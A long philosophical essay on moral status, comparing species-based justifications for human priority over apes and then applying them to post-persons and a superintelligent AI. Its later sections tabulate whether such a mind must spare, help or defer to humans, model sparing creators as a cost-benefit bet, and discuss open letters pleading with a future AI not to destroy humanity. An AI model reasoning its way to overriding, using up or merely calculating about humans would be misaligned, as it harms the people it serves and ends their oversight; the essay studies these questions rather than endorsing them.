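Carl Cohen, an American philosopher who defended animal experiments, argued in 1986 that nobody should test humans one by one for the capacity to make moral judgements, because humans are the kind of being that can make them, and someone who can't still belongs to that kind. John Finnis, a natural law philosopher, holds that every human has a rational nature from the start of life and keeps it even if illness or injury prevents her from ever using it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon says we can wrong at least any being of a kind that can normally judge reasons and act on them. He adds that being born to humans is itself a strong reason to give someone the same status as other humans.

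Cohen has to explain how status passes from typical members of a species to the others. Having a family of musicians doesn't earn a tone-deaf child a place in the orchestra. Defenders reply that a living thing's species sets a real standard for it. By that standard, a dog with three legs lacks something and a snake with none doesn't. This explains why severe disability can be a misfortune for a human when similar limits are not a misfortune for an ape. But misfortune by itself doesn't obviously raise anyone's status. Finnis avoids the problem because he thinks the disabled woman has a rational nature of her own. But if she never shows any sign of it, the only evidence for it is that her parents were human.

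The standard counterexample is a single animal that gains human intelligence. James Rachels imagined a chimpanzee that learns to read and speak English. If moral status depends only on what is normal for a species, scientists could still use this chimpanzee in any experiment they may perform on other chimpanzees, which almost nobody would accept. McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’* (2015), describes a dog whose brain grows new tissue after gene therapy. Over several years the dog becomes a person, much as a child does, while remaining the same animal and a member of the same species.

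A defender can answer that a being can have full status either by belonging to a rational kind or by being rational itself. The clever chimpanzee then qualifies through its own abilities. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics complain that such two-part accounts don't explain why humans qualify by species alone while animals have to show particular abilities. The accounts also have a problem if a species' norm shifts. If gene therapy made most chimpanzees as rational as humans, the untreated ones would belong to a rational kind and gain full status, though nothing about them had changed. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, rejects the argument from the nature of the kind for humans as well.

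### Genes and what might have been

S. Matthew Liao tries to base moral status on a feature of the individual, its genes. On his account, a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning genes that in suitable conditions would produce someone able to act for moral reasons. An infant born without a higher brain usually has this basis, because theloss usually results from a problem during development in the womb, not from the infant's genes. Apes lack it, but an ape that had it would qualify, so the test doesn't depend on species.

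Liao's test also gives rights to nearly all human embryos, which many people would find unacceptable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The test must also distinguish genomes that contain the basis for moral agency from genomes that don't, and severe disability often has a genetic cause. Liao could reply that a faulty gene only blocks a basis that is still there, but would then have to say how many faults would remove it. Russell DiSilvestro proposes a broader test, which requires only the capacity to acquire the relevant capacities. All humans pass it because some future technology might supply those capacities, but McMahan's dog would pass it too.

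Kagan holds that someone who could have been a person has extra moral status for that reason, a view he calls modal personism. He thinks it describes most people's beliefs better than speciesism does. McMahan calls it the best defence so far of the moral importance of being human but raises several objections.

If McMahan is right about identity, Kagan's view would not cover most people with severe cognitive disabilities. McMahan thinks that each of us is essentially a mind and began to exist only when a brain became capable of consciousness. In most people with severe cognitive disabilities, he says, the physical basis for personhood was lost before the brain reached that point, so they could never have been persons. McMahan admits that this theory is controversial, but Kagan also accepts a smaller exception. If someone could not have existed without their genetic disability, Kagan sees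 no reason to rank them above an animal with a similar mind, though he doubts that such cases are common.

McMahan also objects that Kagan's definition leaves out beings that can still become persons, such as healthy newborns. On its own, this definition gives extra status to an infant without a higher brain but not to a healthy one. If Kagan includes potential persons and ranks them by how close they are to personhood, a late foetus may count for more than a severely disabled adult. Killing the adult would then be less serious than a late abortion, which few people believe.

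Kagan's later book, *How to Count Animals*, counts both what a being may become and what it could have been towards its moral status, according to Sebo's review (2019). These factors only increase a status that the being already has, so they add nothing for an infant that cannot be conscious. They still give different status to people whose lives are alike. DeGrazia asks about two equally impaired infants, only one of whom could have been a person. Modal personism ranks that infant higher, though it is hard to see what a nurse caring for both should do differently. In *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities* (2021), Lloyd argues that common intuitions support Kagan's ranking of humans and animals less than he assumes.

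### Williams on loyalty to one's species

Bernard Williams defends putting humans first without looking for a property that raises them above other animals. His late lecture *The Human Prejudice* starts from the claim that the universe has no point of view. Renaissance Christians thought humans mattered greatly in the scheme of things, while people who feel crushed by the size of the galaxy think humans barely matter in it. Both groups assume a cosmic scale of importance, which Williams thinks doesn't exist. Humans can still matter a great deal to each other, and someone who puts humans first need not claim anything more.

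Critics reply that a preference without a reason is a prejudice, like racism. Williams answers that racists and sexists rarely treated race or sex as a sufficient reason. When they had to defend themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they oppressed. He argues that "It's a human being" works as a reason without such support. Rescuers at a burning building don't ask what else is true of the people trapped inside. Citing language or technology wouldn't strengthen the reason, because people value these things partly because they are human activities, and insects have evolved in equally spectacular ways. Williams concedes that none of this proves the preference isn't a prejudice.

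He then argues that if Singer wants a justification for the importance of being human, Singer must also justify the importance of self-awareness and rationality. A philosopher may reply that these abilities matter because people value them, but people value being human as well. A philosopher who says instead that the universe is simply better for containing these abilities has brought back the cosmic scale, as though our abilities were "being cheered on by the universe".

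Singer's deeper answer is that suffering matters no matter who suffers. Utilitarians often explain this with an ideal observer who knows of all the suffering in the world and takes it in impartially. Williams thinks that anyone who fully took it in, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu object that this argument works only against someone who wants to reduce suffering and ignores happiness. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams by arguing that no sane being could absorb so much pain and then calmly weigh it against pleasure. Grau may be right, but this does little to weaken Singer's view, because a judge can give two injuries equal weight without feeling either.

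Williams regarded sympathy for animals as part of a humane outlook and thought opponents of speciesism were often right about particular policies. But animals can't ask for a justification or assess one, so he held that the only question about them is how humans should treat them.

### The alien rulers

Williams then imagines visitors from space who can argue back. He finds the case easy if they come to destroy or eat us, because people will defend themselves and debating the invaders' rights would be crazy. The case is harder if the visitors are kind but unforgettably disgusting, and want to live closely with us and make the world more like themselves.

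In Williams's main case, the aliens are pleasant to look at, benevolent, fair, and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that these societies need active management and that too much cultural independence or attachment to one's own species makes them unstable. So they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and, where necessary, of some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist by appealing to loyalty to their species, much as a small nation might appeal to its identity when a larger one tries to absorb it. Williams's main point is that people already rely on this loyalty when they give special consideration to humans. They don't notice because no other species on Earth can make the same appeal on its own behalf.

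Williams then supposes that the aliens conclude, after careful study, that humans will never improve and that this part of the universe would be better without them. Someone who rejects loyalty to species might have to agree, or at least couldn't rule out that their reluctance was another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

Singer replied that he would be on the side that does what is right. In the passage that Grau quotes, Singer calls the scenario fantastic but says that if removing humanity were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should accept it. He compares the resisters' answer to "my tribe, right or wrong", and notes that "tribe" could equally mean a race or a religion. A racist could therefore defend his own loyalty in Williams's words. Singer (2004) also observes in *Outsiders* that thinkers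 in many times and places have found it obvious that they owed more to people of their own race or religion.

This is a good objection to treating loyalty as its own justification. Williams mentions the lies and violence that often accompany group loyalty, but he gives no test for telling a decent loyalty from a vicious one. Singer's willingness to side with the aliens is less convincing. A person can object to being killed or having her mind remade without appealing to her species, because she can say that nobody may do this to any person without consent. Williams discusses principles that humans and aliens might share, but he doubts that these principles would protect human peculiarities. They might still protect human lives. Savulescu also defends resistance, but on grounds of self-interest, which Grau says is no longer a moral argument.

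Even when loyalty to one's kind is decent, there are limits to what it can justify. McMahan writes in *Bernard Williams A Reminiscence* that it can't justify the range of practices Williams presumably wanted to defend. A father may buy medicine for his own child before he helps a stranger's, but he may not take the stranger's kidney. Similarly, loyalty may justify giving the last dose of a medicine to a disabled man instead of an ape, but infecting the ape to find a cure for the man needs some other defence.

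### Kittay and her daughter

The American philosopher Eva Kittay writes about her daughter Sesha, who has very severe cognitive disabilities, doesn't speak and needs help with almost everything. She describes Sesha's delight in music and her affection for the people around her. Kittay thinks Sesha's moral status comes from her place in human relationships and doesn't depend on her abilities. On her account, every human is some mother's child, in the sense that they would have died if no one had cared for them. A parent who gives this care is also asking other people to treat the child as someone who matters, and if they refuse, they wrong the parent as well as the child.

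At a 2008 conference on cognitive disability, Singer asked Kittay which morally significant psychological capacities people with profound disabilities have that animals lack. Kittay rejected the terms of the question and thought Singer should have to show that the two groups were alike. She later wrote that philosophers should learn about the people they use as examples and be modest about what they don't know. This is a fair criticism of anyone who writes about actual people from a diagnosis alone, but it doesn't defeat an argument about a hypothetical case.

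McMahan replies that the special duties of relatives don't amount to moral status, because moral status has to give reasons even to people who have never met Kittay's daughter Sesha or her family. Kittay answers that strangers must respect the relationship and support the people who do the caring. McMahan can agree, but this seems to be a duty to Sesha's mother, and Kittay wants to show that strangers owe something to Sesha herself.

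Häyry (2016), in *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies*, argues that neither theory alone supports its author's conclusions. He thinks both philosophers really start from deep convictions about who must be included among moral equals. This is plausible, since Kittay would be unlikely to stop believing in Sesha's equality if her theory failed.

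Singer's *Speciesism and moral status* (2009) proposes replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that also applies to animals. Brison (2021), in *Valuing the Lives of People with Profound Intellectual Disabilities*, shares Singer's aim of raising the standing of animals but argues that his strategy, and McMahan's, fails to achieve it. Ranking a disabled woman with a pig does not by itself make the pig better off.

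### People without relatives and apes with human families

If moral status depends on actual affection, a man with profound disabilities whose parents are dead and who has no visitors has a lower status than Sesha, though he needs protection more. Kittay can reply that he is some mother's child too, and that this remains true after she dies. But a chimpanzee is also some mother's child, and its mother carries and nurses it for years. To exclude the chimpanzee, Kittay has to require a human mother, which makes status depend on species.

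On a related view, people who clearly have full moral status can confer it on others. *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* argues that most people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities are persons in their own right, and that the rest deserve equal consideration because they stand in a special relation to persons. This would include the man without visitors if belonging to the same society is enough, but it may not if the relation requires someone to love him.

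Apes raised by people present the opposite problem. Lucy, a chimpanzee born in 1964, grew up in Oklahoma with Maurice and Jane Temerlin, who treated her as a daughter. When she was about 12, they sent her to Gambia to learn to live in the wild, and she died there some ten years later. If relationships create moral status, Lucy had more than a laboratory chimpanzee of the same age, and perhaps lost some when the Temerlins gave her up. It is more plausible that her status was the same as any other chimpanzee's, but that the Temerlins owed her more than other people did because they had made her dependent on them. On this view, relationships explain who has to look after whom, but moral status must have some other basis.

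### "Human being" as a moral notion

Cora Diamond thinks that Singer and many of his critics begin in the wrong place. In *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978), she points out that people don't eat their dead, even when someone has died in an accident and the meat would be good to eat. Neither the dead person's interests nor his intelligence explains this well. People also give babies names and hold funerals. In Diamond's view, people learn what a human being is by growing up with these customs, rather than adopting the customs after working out that humans have valuable capacities. The idea they learn is a moral one from the start, and it includes people with severe disabilities.

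One objection to justifications based on species is that species is only a matter of chromosomes and interbreeding. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the people around us have bodies based on silicon instead of carbon. He thinks hardly anyone would mind, and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that the example only shows that the biologist's concept of species doesn't matter, because the silicon people would still be human beings in the everyday sense. He also cites Elizabeth Anderson's observation that a child has a right to learn a language while even the cleverest chimpanzee does not.

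Diamond is a vegetarian and describes animals as fellow creatures, so her view allows for strong concern for apes. McMahan objects that customs can be wrong. If a moral theory can't make sense of how people treat their dead, either the custom or the theory might be at fault, and Diamond needs a way to tell which. Customs have also taught people to see disabled humans as something less. In the care home that Amelie Green described, staff served residents at a makeshift table and called them "it". Diamond can say that the staff failed to see the residents as human beings. The episode supports her claim that small practices shape what people see, but it also means that the moral notion she relies on can weaken where it is most needed.

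### Flourishing as a member of one's species

Martha Nussbaum instead uses species to work out what a being needs. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she argues that justice requires giving each individual a decent minimum of certain capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do and be what matters in a life like theirs. For humans, these include health, bodily safety, play, friendship and some control over one's surroundings. The list differs for other species, and an ape needs room to move, the company of other apes and freedom from pain.

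She argues that because Sesha Kittay lives among humans, Sesha needs whatever help would let her take part in human life, and that if Sesha can't exercise some capability herself, a guardian should do it for her as far as possible. A chimpanzee with similar mental abilities has no comparable claim to speech therapy, because chimpanzees flourish together without human language. The species norm therefore justifies treating the two differently without ranking either above the other. This fits the finding that spending on the two groups largely follows need.

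Some disability advocates dislike the species norm because it makes an unusual life look like a failed version of a normal one. Sesha may be thriving in ways that Nussbaum's list leaves out. Nussbaum also has to judge for herself which parts of a species' life are valuable, since chimpanzees in the wild kill members of neighbouring groups and she doesn't want to promote that. And her theory gives little help in choosing between a man and an ape who both need a hospital's only dose of medicine to live, because both fall below the minimum.

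### Contracts and those who cannot bargain

Contract theories base morality on rules that people would agree to. In the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, people accept limits on their conduct because they gain when others do the same. Someone who can neither contribute nor threaten has nothing to bargain with. David Gauthier, the best-known recent defender of this approach, accepted in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it leaves out animals and people with severe congenital disabilities. Rawls's theory protects the weak better, because the people who choose its principles don't know their place in society. But Rawls assumes they will all be able to cooperate throughout their lives, and sets severe disability aside for later.

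In Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, whatever their bargaining power. A trustee could object on behalf of someone who can't. The trustee of a woman with profound disabilities would reject a principle that let doctors leave her pneumonia untreated, but a chimpanzee's trustee would also reject one that let researchers infect it with hepatitis. Scanlon discusses trustees for animals without ruling them out, though he also considers the view that animal pain gives us reasons without our owing animals a justification. He can give the woman a trustee and refuse the chimpanzee one only by relying on his claim about being born to humans, so the contract adds little to the argument from kind.

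Mark Rowlands extends Rawls's theory in a similar way. He argues that nobody deserves to be born clever any more than to be born rich, so the people choosing the principles shouldn't know how intelligent they will be, or even which species they will belong to. They would then have good reason to protect apes. Imagining that one might have been a chimpanzee is strange, but hardly stranger than imagining that one might have been a human who could never reason.

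In *The Animals Issue* (1992), Peter Carruthers rejects the idea of having trustees represent animals in the social contract. He argues that rational agents make the contract to regulate their dealings with each other and have no need to include anyone else. He still wants the contract to protect every human and offers two reasons.

His slippery slope argument is that no sharp line separates an infant from an older child, or a severely disabled adult from a mildly disabled one. If officials granted rights according to rationality, they would abuse the power or make mistakes, and people who do qualify would suffer. The line between humans and animals is obvious to everyone, so it is safer to draw it there. History gives this some support, since states sterilised many people who, like Carrie Buck, probably had no intellectual disability. But several ancient societies allowed parents to abandon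 newborns without going on to allow the killing of older children. The argument also protects the disabled man only because other people might be next. If doctors could reliably identify infants without a higher brain, it would give little reason to protect those infants. And a line that included the great apes would be just as easy to see, because no living animal is intermediate between an ape and a monkey.

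Carruthers's other argument is that rational agents who want peace would agree to protect all humans, because most people love their children and relatives whatever their abilities and would resist a system that left them without rights. The parents who sued over Willowbrook showed this kind of resistance. But for decades before the lawsuit, doctors had persuaded parents to send disabled children to institutions for life, and American society remained stable. The argument also makes the protection of the man without visitors depend on strangers' love for other disabled people. Apes would gain the same protection if enough people came to love them as fiercely, so the argument depends on how many people care and how hard they would fight.

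Carruthers argues that harming an animal can be wrong only because of what it shows about the person who does it. He imagines an astronaut who will never see another human and torments her cat out of boredom. On his view, her act is wrong because it shows that she is cruel, though she owes the cat nothing. Critics think this reverses the explanation, since it is hard to say why enjoying the cat's pain is a vice if the pain doesn't matter for the cat's own sake.

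### The justifications compared

The table sets out what each justification would provide if it succeeded.

| Justification | People with severe cognitive disabilities | Great apes |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the kind | Full status | Lower status, except perhaps for an ape with human intelligence |
| Genetic basis for moral agency | Full status for most; unclear for some genetic conditions | No status from this source |
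| Modal personism | Extra status for those who could have been persons | Status from actual capacities, unless enhancement is possible |
| Loyalty to species | Priority from other humans | Sympathy without priority |
| Relationships of care | Full status if human birth is enough; insecure if someone has to care | Special duties to apes whom people have raised |
| "Human being" as a moral notion | Full membership | Concern as fellow creatures |
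| Species-specific capabilities | A decent minimum of a human life, with a guardian's help | A decent minimum of an ape's life |
| Contract with trustees | Full protection | The same, unless only humans get trustees |
| Slippery slope and social stability | Full protection, for the sake of other people | Protection only through rules against cruelty |

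## What a more capable mind would owe humans

Anyone who ranks humans above apes because humans reason better has to say what happens when something reasons better than humans. The difficulty takes three steps:

1. A typical human has higher moral status than an ape because her mental capacities are far greater.
2. Some possible mind has capacities that exceed hers by as much as hers exceed the ape's.
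3. So that mind would have higher moral status than she has.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to hold, as Singer does, that moral status doesn't rise with capacity at all. Another is to base human status on something other than capacity. Most of the published debate concerns a third, that capacity matters only until a being has enough of it. People would most like this third answer to be true, so it needs careful checking.

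Philosophers call a being with higher moral status than a person a "post-person", and an ordinary person a "mere person". They mostly think of post-persons as humans altered by gene therapy or brain implants, but an AI with the same capacities would raise the same problem if it had interests of its own.

### Whether status can rise above persons

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that enhancement probably can't give anyone a higher moral status than persons have. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, quotes the argument at length before arguing against it. For Buchanan, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, answer to others for its actions and hold them to account. Any being with this capacity has the status of a person, however well it reasons. Improving a person's reasoning would therefore produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of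 being". Buchanan also regards persons as inviolable, which seems to leave no room for a higher status. He adds that nobody has described what a threshold above personhood would be like, though he accepts that this doesn't prove such a threshold impossible.

The philosopher Thomas Douglas distinguishes two kinds of threshold for moral status. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in capacity changes a being's status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements change nothing but very large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students in the intermediate class differ a good deal in ability, but a student who improves enough moves up. All known persons could similarly share one moral status despite their differences in capacity. Their equality is consistent with either kind of threshold, so it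 can't show that no higher status exists.

McMahan replies that having a higher moral status than persons could mean being less violable. Most people would accept sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town, so persons are very hard to sacrifice permissibly but not absolutely inviolable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that killing one innocent person is right only if it saves at least 10,000 others. A post-person would be less violable if killing it were right only to save at least a million persons. This makes higher status coherent but doesn't show whether any being could have it.

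DeGrazia imagines a more capable population in 2145, whose ancestors had their genes altered. They typically learn 10 to 12 languages and remember their early childhoods clearly. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and their judgment is as good under stress as at leisure. Weakness of will is so rare among them that they treat it as a disorder. Some of them conclude that only reliable moral agents are nearly inviolable, and that haphazard agents like us may be sacrificed for a greater good.

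Buchanan could say that haphazard agents are still accountable, which is all his threshold requires. DeGrazia answers that a trained dog is slightly accountable too, since its owner can expect it to come when called and not to bite family friends. If the dog has a lower status than we do because it is much less accountable, then we would have a lower status than the people of 2145 for the same reason. He concludes that they would have about as much reason to rank themselves above us as we have to rank ourselves above animals.

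In *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (2012), Buchanan maintains that DeGrazia's superior beings would be more admirable than us without having higher moral status, and that even the cleverest dog isn't accountable for reasons. In *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), DeGrazia grants that Buchanan makes a decent case about dogs. But children are a harder case for Buchanan. A two-year-old can't justify what she does, but she gradually acquires the ability and usually has it by twelve. If accountability grows by degrees until adulthood, it's hard to see why it must stop growing then.

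*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further than DeGrazia, arguing that people who rank persons above animals out of respect for persons' capacities must also give radically enhanced persons a still higher threshold. By contrast, according to *Weak transhumanism*, J. Gray argued in 2020 that radical enhancement could lower someone's moral status.

Agar argues that if a kind of reasoning defines post-persons, anyone who fully understood it could do it, at least haltingly, and would then be a post-person. We should therefore expect to be unable to state the criteria for this higher threshold. He thinks they probably exist anyway, because we already know of three levels of status, those of rocks, sentient animals and persons. Since capacity has no upper limit, it would be surprising if there were no fourth level in the vast range above us.

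Agar's argument from three levels of moral status is weaker than he suggests. One of the levels is no moral status at all, and philosophers such as Singer deny that the other two are different levels. Agar also confuses understanding a capacity with having it. A colour-blind scientist can explain exactly what other people's eyes detect. The people DeGrazia imagines in 2145 are easy to understand because their abilities are stronger versions of ours. Still, the burden of proof seems to be on Buchanan. He needs to explain why differences in capacity matter a great deal below the level of persons but not at all above it, and he can't do so by appealing to human equality.

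### What higher status would permit

Moral status matters most when one party must lose. If post-persons ranked as far above humans as most people think humans rank above apes, a doctor with one dose of medicine should give it to a post-person over a human. Many people accept killing an animal to save a human, so a surgeon might also be right to kill a human for organs that would save a post-person. If the difference in status were small, it might show only in emergencies like the failing reactor. Douglas suggested this to Agar, who thinks the gap would be much larger, like the gaps between rocks, animals and persons.

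Agar worries less about emergencies, which are rare, than about what he calls supreme opportunities, which are chances to gain a large benefit by sacrificing someone. Humans routinely take such opportunities with animals, for food and for medical research. Researchers use monkeys because they are related to us and get similar diseases. Mere persons would be related to post-persons in the same way, which would make them good experimental subjects. They couldn't expect much in return, just as rhesus monkeys aren't given the Parkinson's treatments that experiments on monkeys helped to develop.

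All of this assumes that post-persons never do wrong. In Agar's story they treat us exactly as we deserve, so we would have a complaint only against whoever created them. He concludes that we should avoid the risk of creating post-persons, because nobody has a duty to create them and, once they exist, their needs take precedence over ours.

Agar's argument depends on why persons are now protected from sacrifice. One explanation is that they can reason about what to do, which would still be true after post-persons arrived. Agar favours the explanation that persons have the highest status of anyone involved, which they would lose once post-persons arrived. He favours it because people generally think it permissible to sacrifice beings of lower status to benefit those of higher status, as when they feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys.

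Agar's examples leave out people with severe cognitive disabilities. Some of them may lack the capacities that define a person on the accounts he discusses, yet research rules forbid scientists to sacrifice them for the benefit of more capable humans. So at least one large gap in capacity doesn't make it permissible to sacrifice the less capable. Agar could reply that these humans have equal status on some other ground, but then mere persons might share that ground with post-persons. His explanation also has the odd consequence that if astronomers discovered a post-person on a distant planet, humans would turn out never to have had the highest status, and their protection would be weaker than anyone had thought.

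Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, grants that post-persons are possible but rejects the claim that creating them would be wrong. Douglas points out that monkeys are worse off for our existence partly because we mistreat them, whereas Agar's post-persons mistreat nobody. The proper comparison is therefore with a world in which humans treat animals only in justified ways. Animals in that world might not be worse off than if humans had never existed, depending on how much compensation morality requires for justified harms, a question Agar doesn't discuss.

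Douglas also asks us to imagine a world that has every existing animal except persons. A godlike observer can add persons, who will often have rich lives but will make the animals' lives worse. It isn't obvious that adding them would be wrong. If the value of our own lives could justify the harm our existence does to animals, the value of post-persons' lives could justify the harm theirs would do to us. The example is a problem for anyone who is glad that humans exist but objects to creating post-persons. But the observer isn't one of the animals, and it seems reasonable for those who would suffer the harm to refuse it.

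DeGrazia tentatively prefers to drop levels of status and explain differences in treatment by differences in interests. Humans would then rank below no one, but they could still be sacrificed for a being with more to lose. The woman in the earlier example lost 400 units of welfare by dying. A mind with 1,000 years left at 100 units a year would lose 100,000. A doctor who gave equal losses equal weight and added them up would save that mind over 249 such women. The American philosopher Robert Nozick called a being of this kind a utility monster. Regan's lifeboat rule is even worse for humans, because he refuses to add up smaller losses, so a million humans should go overboard to save one post-person.

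### The justifications applied to a stronger mind

The table shows what a mind far more capable than humans would owe them if it accepted each of the main justifications for moral concern. Sparing humans means not killing them or using them up. Helping them means spending resources on their welfare. Deferring to them means letting them run their own lives, even when the mind could do it better.

| Justification the mind holds | Must it spare humans? | Must it help them? | Must it defer to them? |
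|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience: like interests count equally | Yes, unless others would lose more | Yes, where its help does most good | Only if deferring is better for those affected |
| Threshold of personhood, nothing above it | Yes, except perhaps in an extreme emergency | Yes, as persons must help one another | Yes, about their own lives |
| Threshold with a higher one above it | Only until a large enough benefit is at stake | Somewhat, as people now help animals | Hardly |
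| Degrees of status | Yes, against small gains to itself | Yes, at a discount | Slightly, because some autonomy brings some rights |
| Species norm | Yes, if belonging to a rational kind is enough | Yes, up to a decent human life | Yes, because control over one's surroundings is part of such a life |
| Loyalty to one's own kind | Not on this ground | No | No, though humans may resist |
| Relationship | Yes, if it has ties to them | Yes, especially if it made them dependent | Perhaps, as a grown child does with a parent |
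| Contract based on bargaining power | Only while they can offer or threaten something | On the same condition | On the same condition |
| Contract based on principles nobody could reasonably reject | Yes | Yes, at least when help is cheap | Yes |

Sparing humans is much easier to justify than deferring to them. A mind that cared only about suffering and happiness could look after humans very well and leave them no say in anything. Williams's benevolent alien rulers would have passed every test in the table except the one for deference. DeGrazia notes that people don't see paternalism as a serious issue when a father stops his small daughter from drinking alcohol or drags his dog to the vet. It becomes one when somebody overrules a competent adult. Whether a superintelligence should defer to humans therefore depends on whether their competence should be judged by their standards or by its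 own.

Loyalty to one's own kind is the justification that would give a superintelligence the least reason to care about humans, and it's the closest to what many people believe. A superintelligence that reasoned like the participants in *Humans first* who favoured their own species would put other AIs first. Humans could then appeal only to some wider loyalty, perhaps to everything that human culture has shaped, which would work only if the AI saw itself as included.

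Humans have a stronger claim based on relationships, because they would have made the AI. But the AI could quickly become the carer. If humans came to rely on it for food and medicine, it would owe them something because they depended on it, just as the Temerlins owed something to their chimpanzee Lucy. These relationships wouldn't protect humans from a mind that arrived from elsewhere.

Humans also have one advantage over apes in a contract like Scanlon's. They don't need trustees, because they can say which principles they reject and why. That helps only if the stronger mind owes justification to everyone who can ask for it, as Scanlon believes. In a Hobbesian contract, humans would have roughly the status that Gauthier gave animals and people with severe congenital disabilities.

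### McGinn's reversal

The British philosopher Colin McGinn approaches the question through film in "Apes, Humans, Aliens, Vampires and Robots", his chapter in *The Great Ape Project*, edited by Cavalieri and Singer (1993). He begins with a comfortable child who slowly realises that she could have been born into a famine instead. He says social conscience starts with that thought. In his view, adults make the child's earlier mistake about their own species, because they assume that humans had to become dominant.

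Films are where people mostly imagine humans as the weaker party, when aliens enslave humanity, vampires keep a district of humans for their blood, or machines turn on the people who built them. The audience sides with the humans and doesn't think the stronger party is right because it is stronger. McGinn suggests that we take this seriously, ask which principles we would want a stronger species to follow towards us, and then follow them towards apes.

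The reversal in McGinn's story defeats any argument that humans may use apes because they have the power to. It is weaker against someone who believes that greater mental capacity confers higher moral status. That person can say that if apes had evolved much better minds, they would have been entitled to keep us in cages, and that we dislike the idea only out of self-interest. This position is consistent, but few people who rank apes by their abilities would be willing to say it, so they must at least choose between accepting that conclusion and giving up the ranking.

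Someone who believes in a threshold of personhood can avoid even that choice. The humans in these films talk, plan their escape and understand what is happening to them, so a viewer can condemn the vampires for farming persons and still see nothing wrong with experimenting on chimpanzees. To reverse the roles fairly, McGinn would need humans whose minds had declined to the level of an ape's. Most people would still want those humans protected, as they want people with severe cognitive disabilities protected now. But McGinn's case would then rest on the species overlap argument, which the vampires would only make more vivid.

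The vampire example raises the question of need, which the overlap argument leaves out. McGinn mentions that some stories portray vampires sympathetically, as slaves to their biology. A vampire that will starve without human blood has a better excuse than a scientist who could use cell cultures. What a stronger mind would be justified in doing to us could likewise depend on whether it needs to do it.

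McGinn also says we should give apes the rights that "their intrinsic nature demands". If he is right that rights come from a being's own nature, those rights don't change when a more intelligent being appears. This contradicts Agar's explanation of why persons are protected. McGinn's view seems more plausible, because a hospital patient doesn't change when a post-person enters the building.

### Precedent and reciprocity

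McGinn ends with an idea for a screenplay. A couple of million years from now, humans have become sickly and neurotic, while apes have grown clever and built a civilisation. Some unscrupulous gorillas sell humans for experiments and meat, and are bribing officials to make the trade legal. A coalition of good apes and desperate humans opposes them. McGinn asks whether it wouldn't help to be able to tell the apes, who are mostly decent, that we stopped exploiting them in the late twentieth century, long before anyone could force us to.

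If humans had treated apes well, that record would count in their favor with decent apes, but the actual record is mixed. A critic could reasonably say that American and European laboratories stopped experimenting on apes once stopping required little sacrifice. NIH's decision to keep its surplus chimpanzees alive is better evidence of moral concern.

An appeal to precedent might work even on a mind that isn't decent, if it has something to fear. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) argues that however powerful an AI becomes, it may create other agents to act for it far away. Because nothing travels faster than light, the AI can't fully control these agents, and their goals may drift from its own. If it spares the humans who created it, it helps establish a pattern in which agents don't destroy their creators. The paper makes a similar argument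 about aliens, who might judge the AI by what it did to us.

The reasoning can be put as a rough inequality. Let p be the chance that the mind will one day be at the mercy of something stronger, q the amount by which sparing humans raises its chance of receiving mercy, L what it would lose without mercy, and c the cost of sparing humans. Sparing them pays if

p × q × L > c

If p and q are both 1% and L is everything the mind has, the mind should spare humans when doing so means giving up less than one ten-thousandth of what it has.

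The value of p could be small without ruining the argument, but q is a serious problem. It depends on how a stronger being would judge the mind's behaviour, and almost any judgement is possible. The being might reward mercy to the weak, or it might despise the mind for wasting resources on us, in which case q is negative. A tiny chance of meeting a judge who rewards mercy gives the mind no reason to be merciful if a judge who despises mercy is just as likely.

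A stronger being looking for a trustworthy partner would also have to work out why the mind had spared humans. If the mind did so out of fear, that would be little evidence of trustworthiness, because it would stop behaving well once it felt safe.

The norm could also break down from the top. A being that is certain nothing stronger exists has nothing to gain by sparing anyone. The being just below it, if it knew this, couldn't expect mercy and would have no reason to show any, and the same would be true at each level down to the AI and us. Uncertainty prevents this, because each mind has some reason to follow the norm as long as none can be sure that it is the strongest, and it is hard to be sure of that in a very large universe.

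Even if this argument works, it gives the mind only a prudential reason. It doesn't show that the mind owes humans anything, and humans would have no grounds for complaint if the mind recalculated p and changed its policy.

Reciprocity differs from precedent because humans themselves would repay the good treatment. Miller and colleagues promise that if a superintelligence respects humanity and is living in a simulation they can influence, they will treat it kindly. Commenters on their letter proposed a broader commitment to grant AI systems rights and avoid threatening them. This looks more promising before an AI becomes powerful, because a mind that already controls everything doesn't need our kindness, though it could still be grateful for kindness it had received. Gratitude is a moral reason, so it influences only a mind that has some morality.

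### Letters to a future AI

The creator argument comes from a small literature of open letters addressed to a future AI. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017) is an early example, and Miller and colleagues drew on it for the letter they posted in March 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The letters mostly assume an AI that neither loves nor hates humans and could use their atoms for something else. The arguments in them differ in what they would require of that AI.

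| Argument for sparing humans | What the AI has to care about | What it has to believe about its prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans may turn out to be useful, and bringing them back could cost more than keeping them | Almost any long-term goal | It will learn things that could change its plans |
| Killing them would be a breach of property rights | Gains from trade | It will deal with other powerful AIs |
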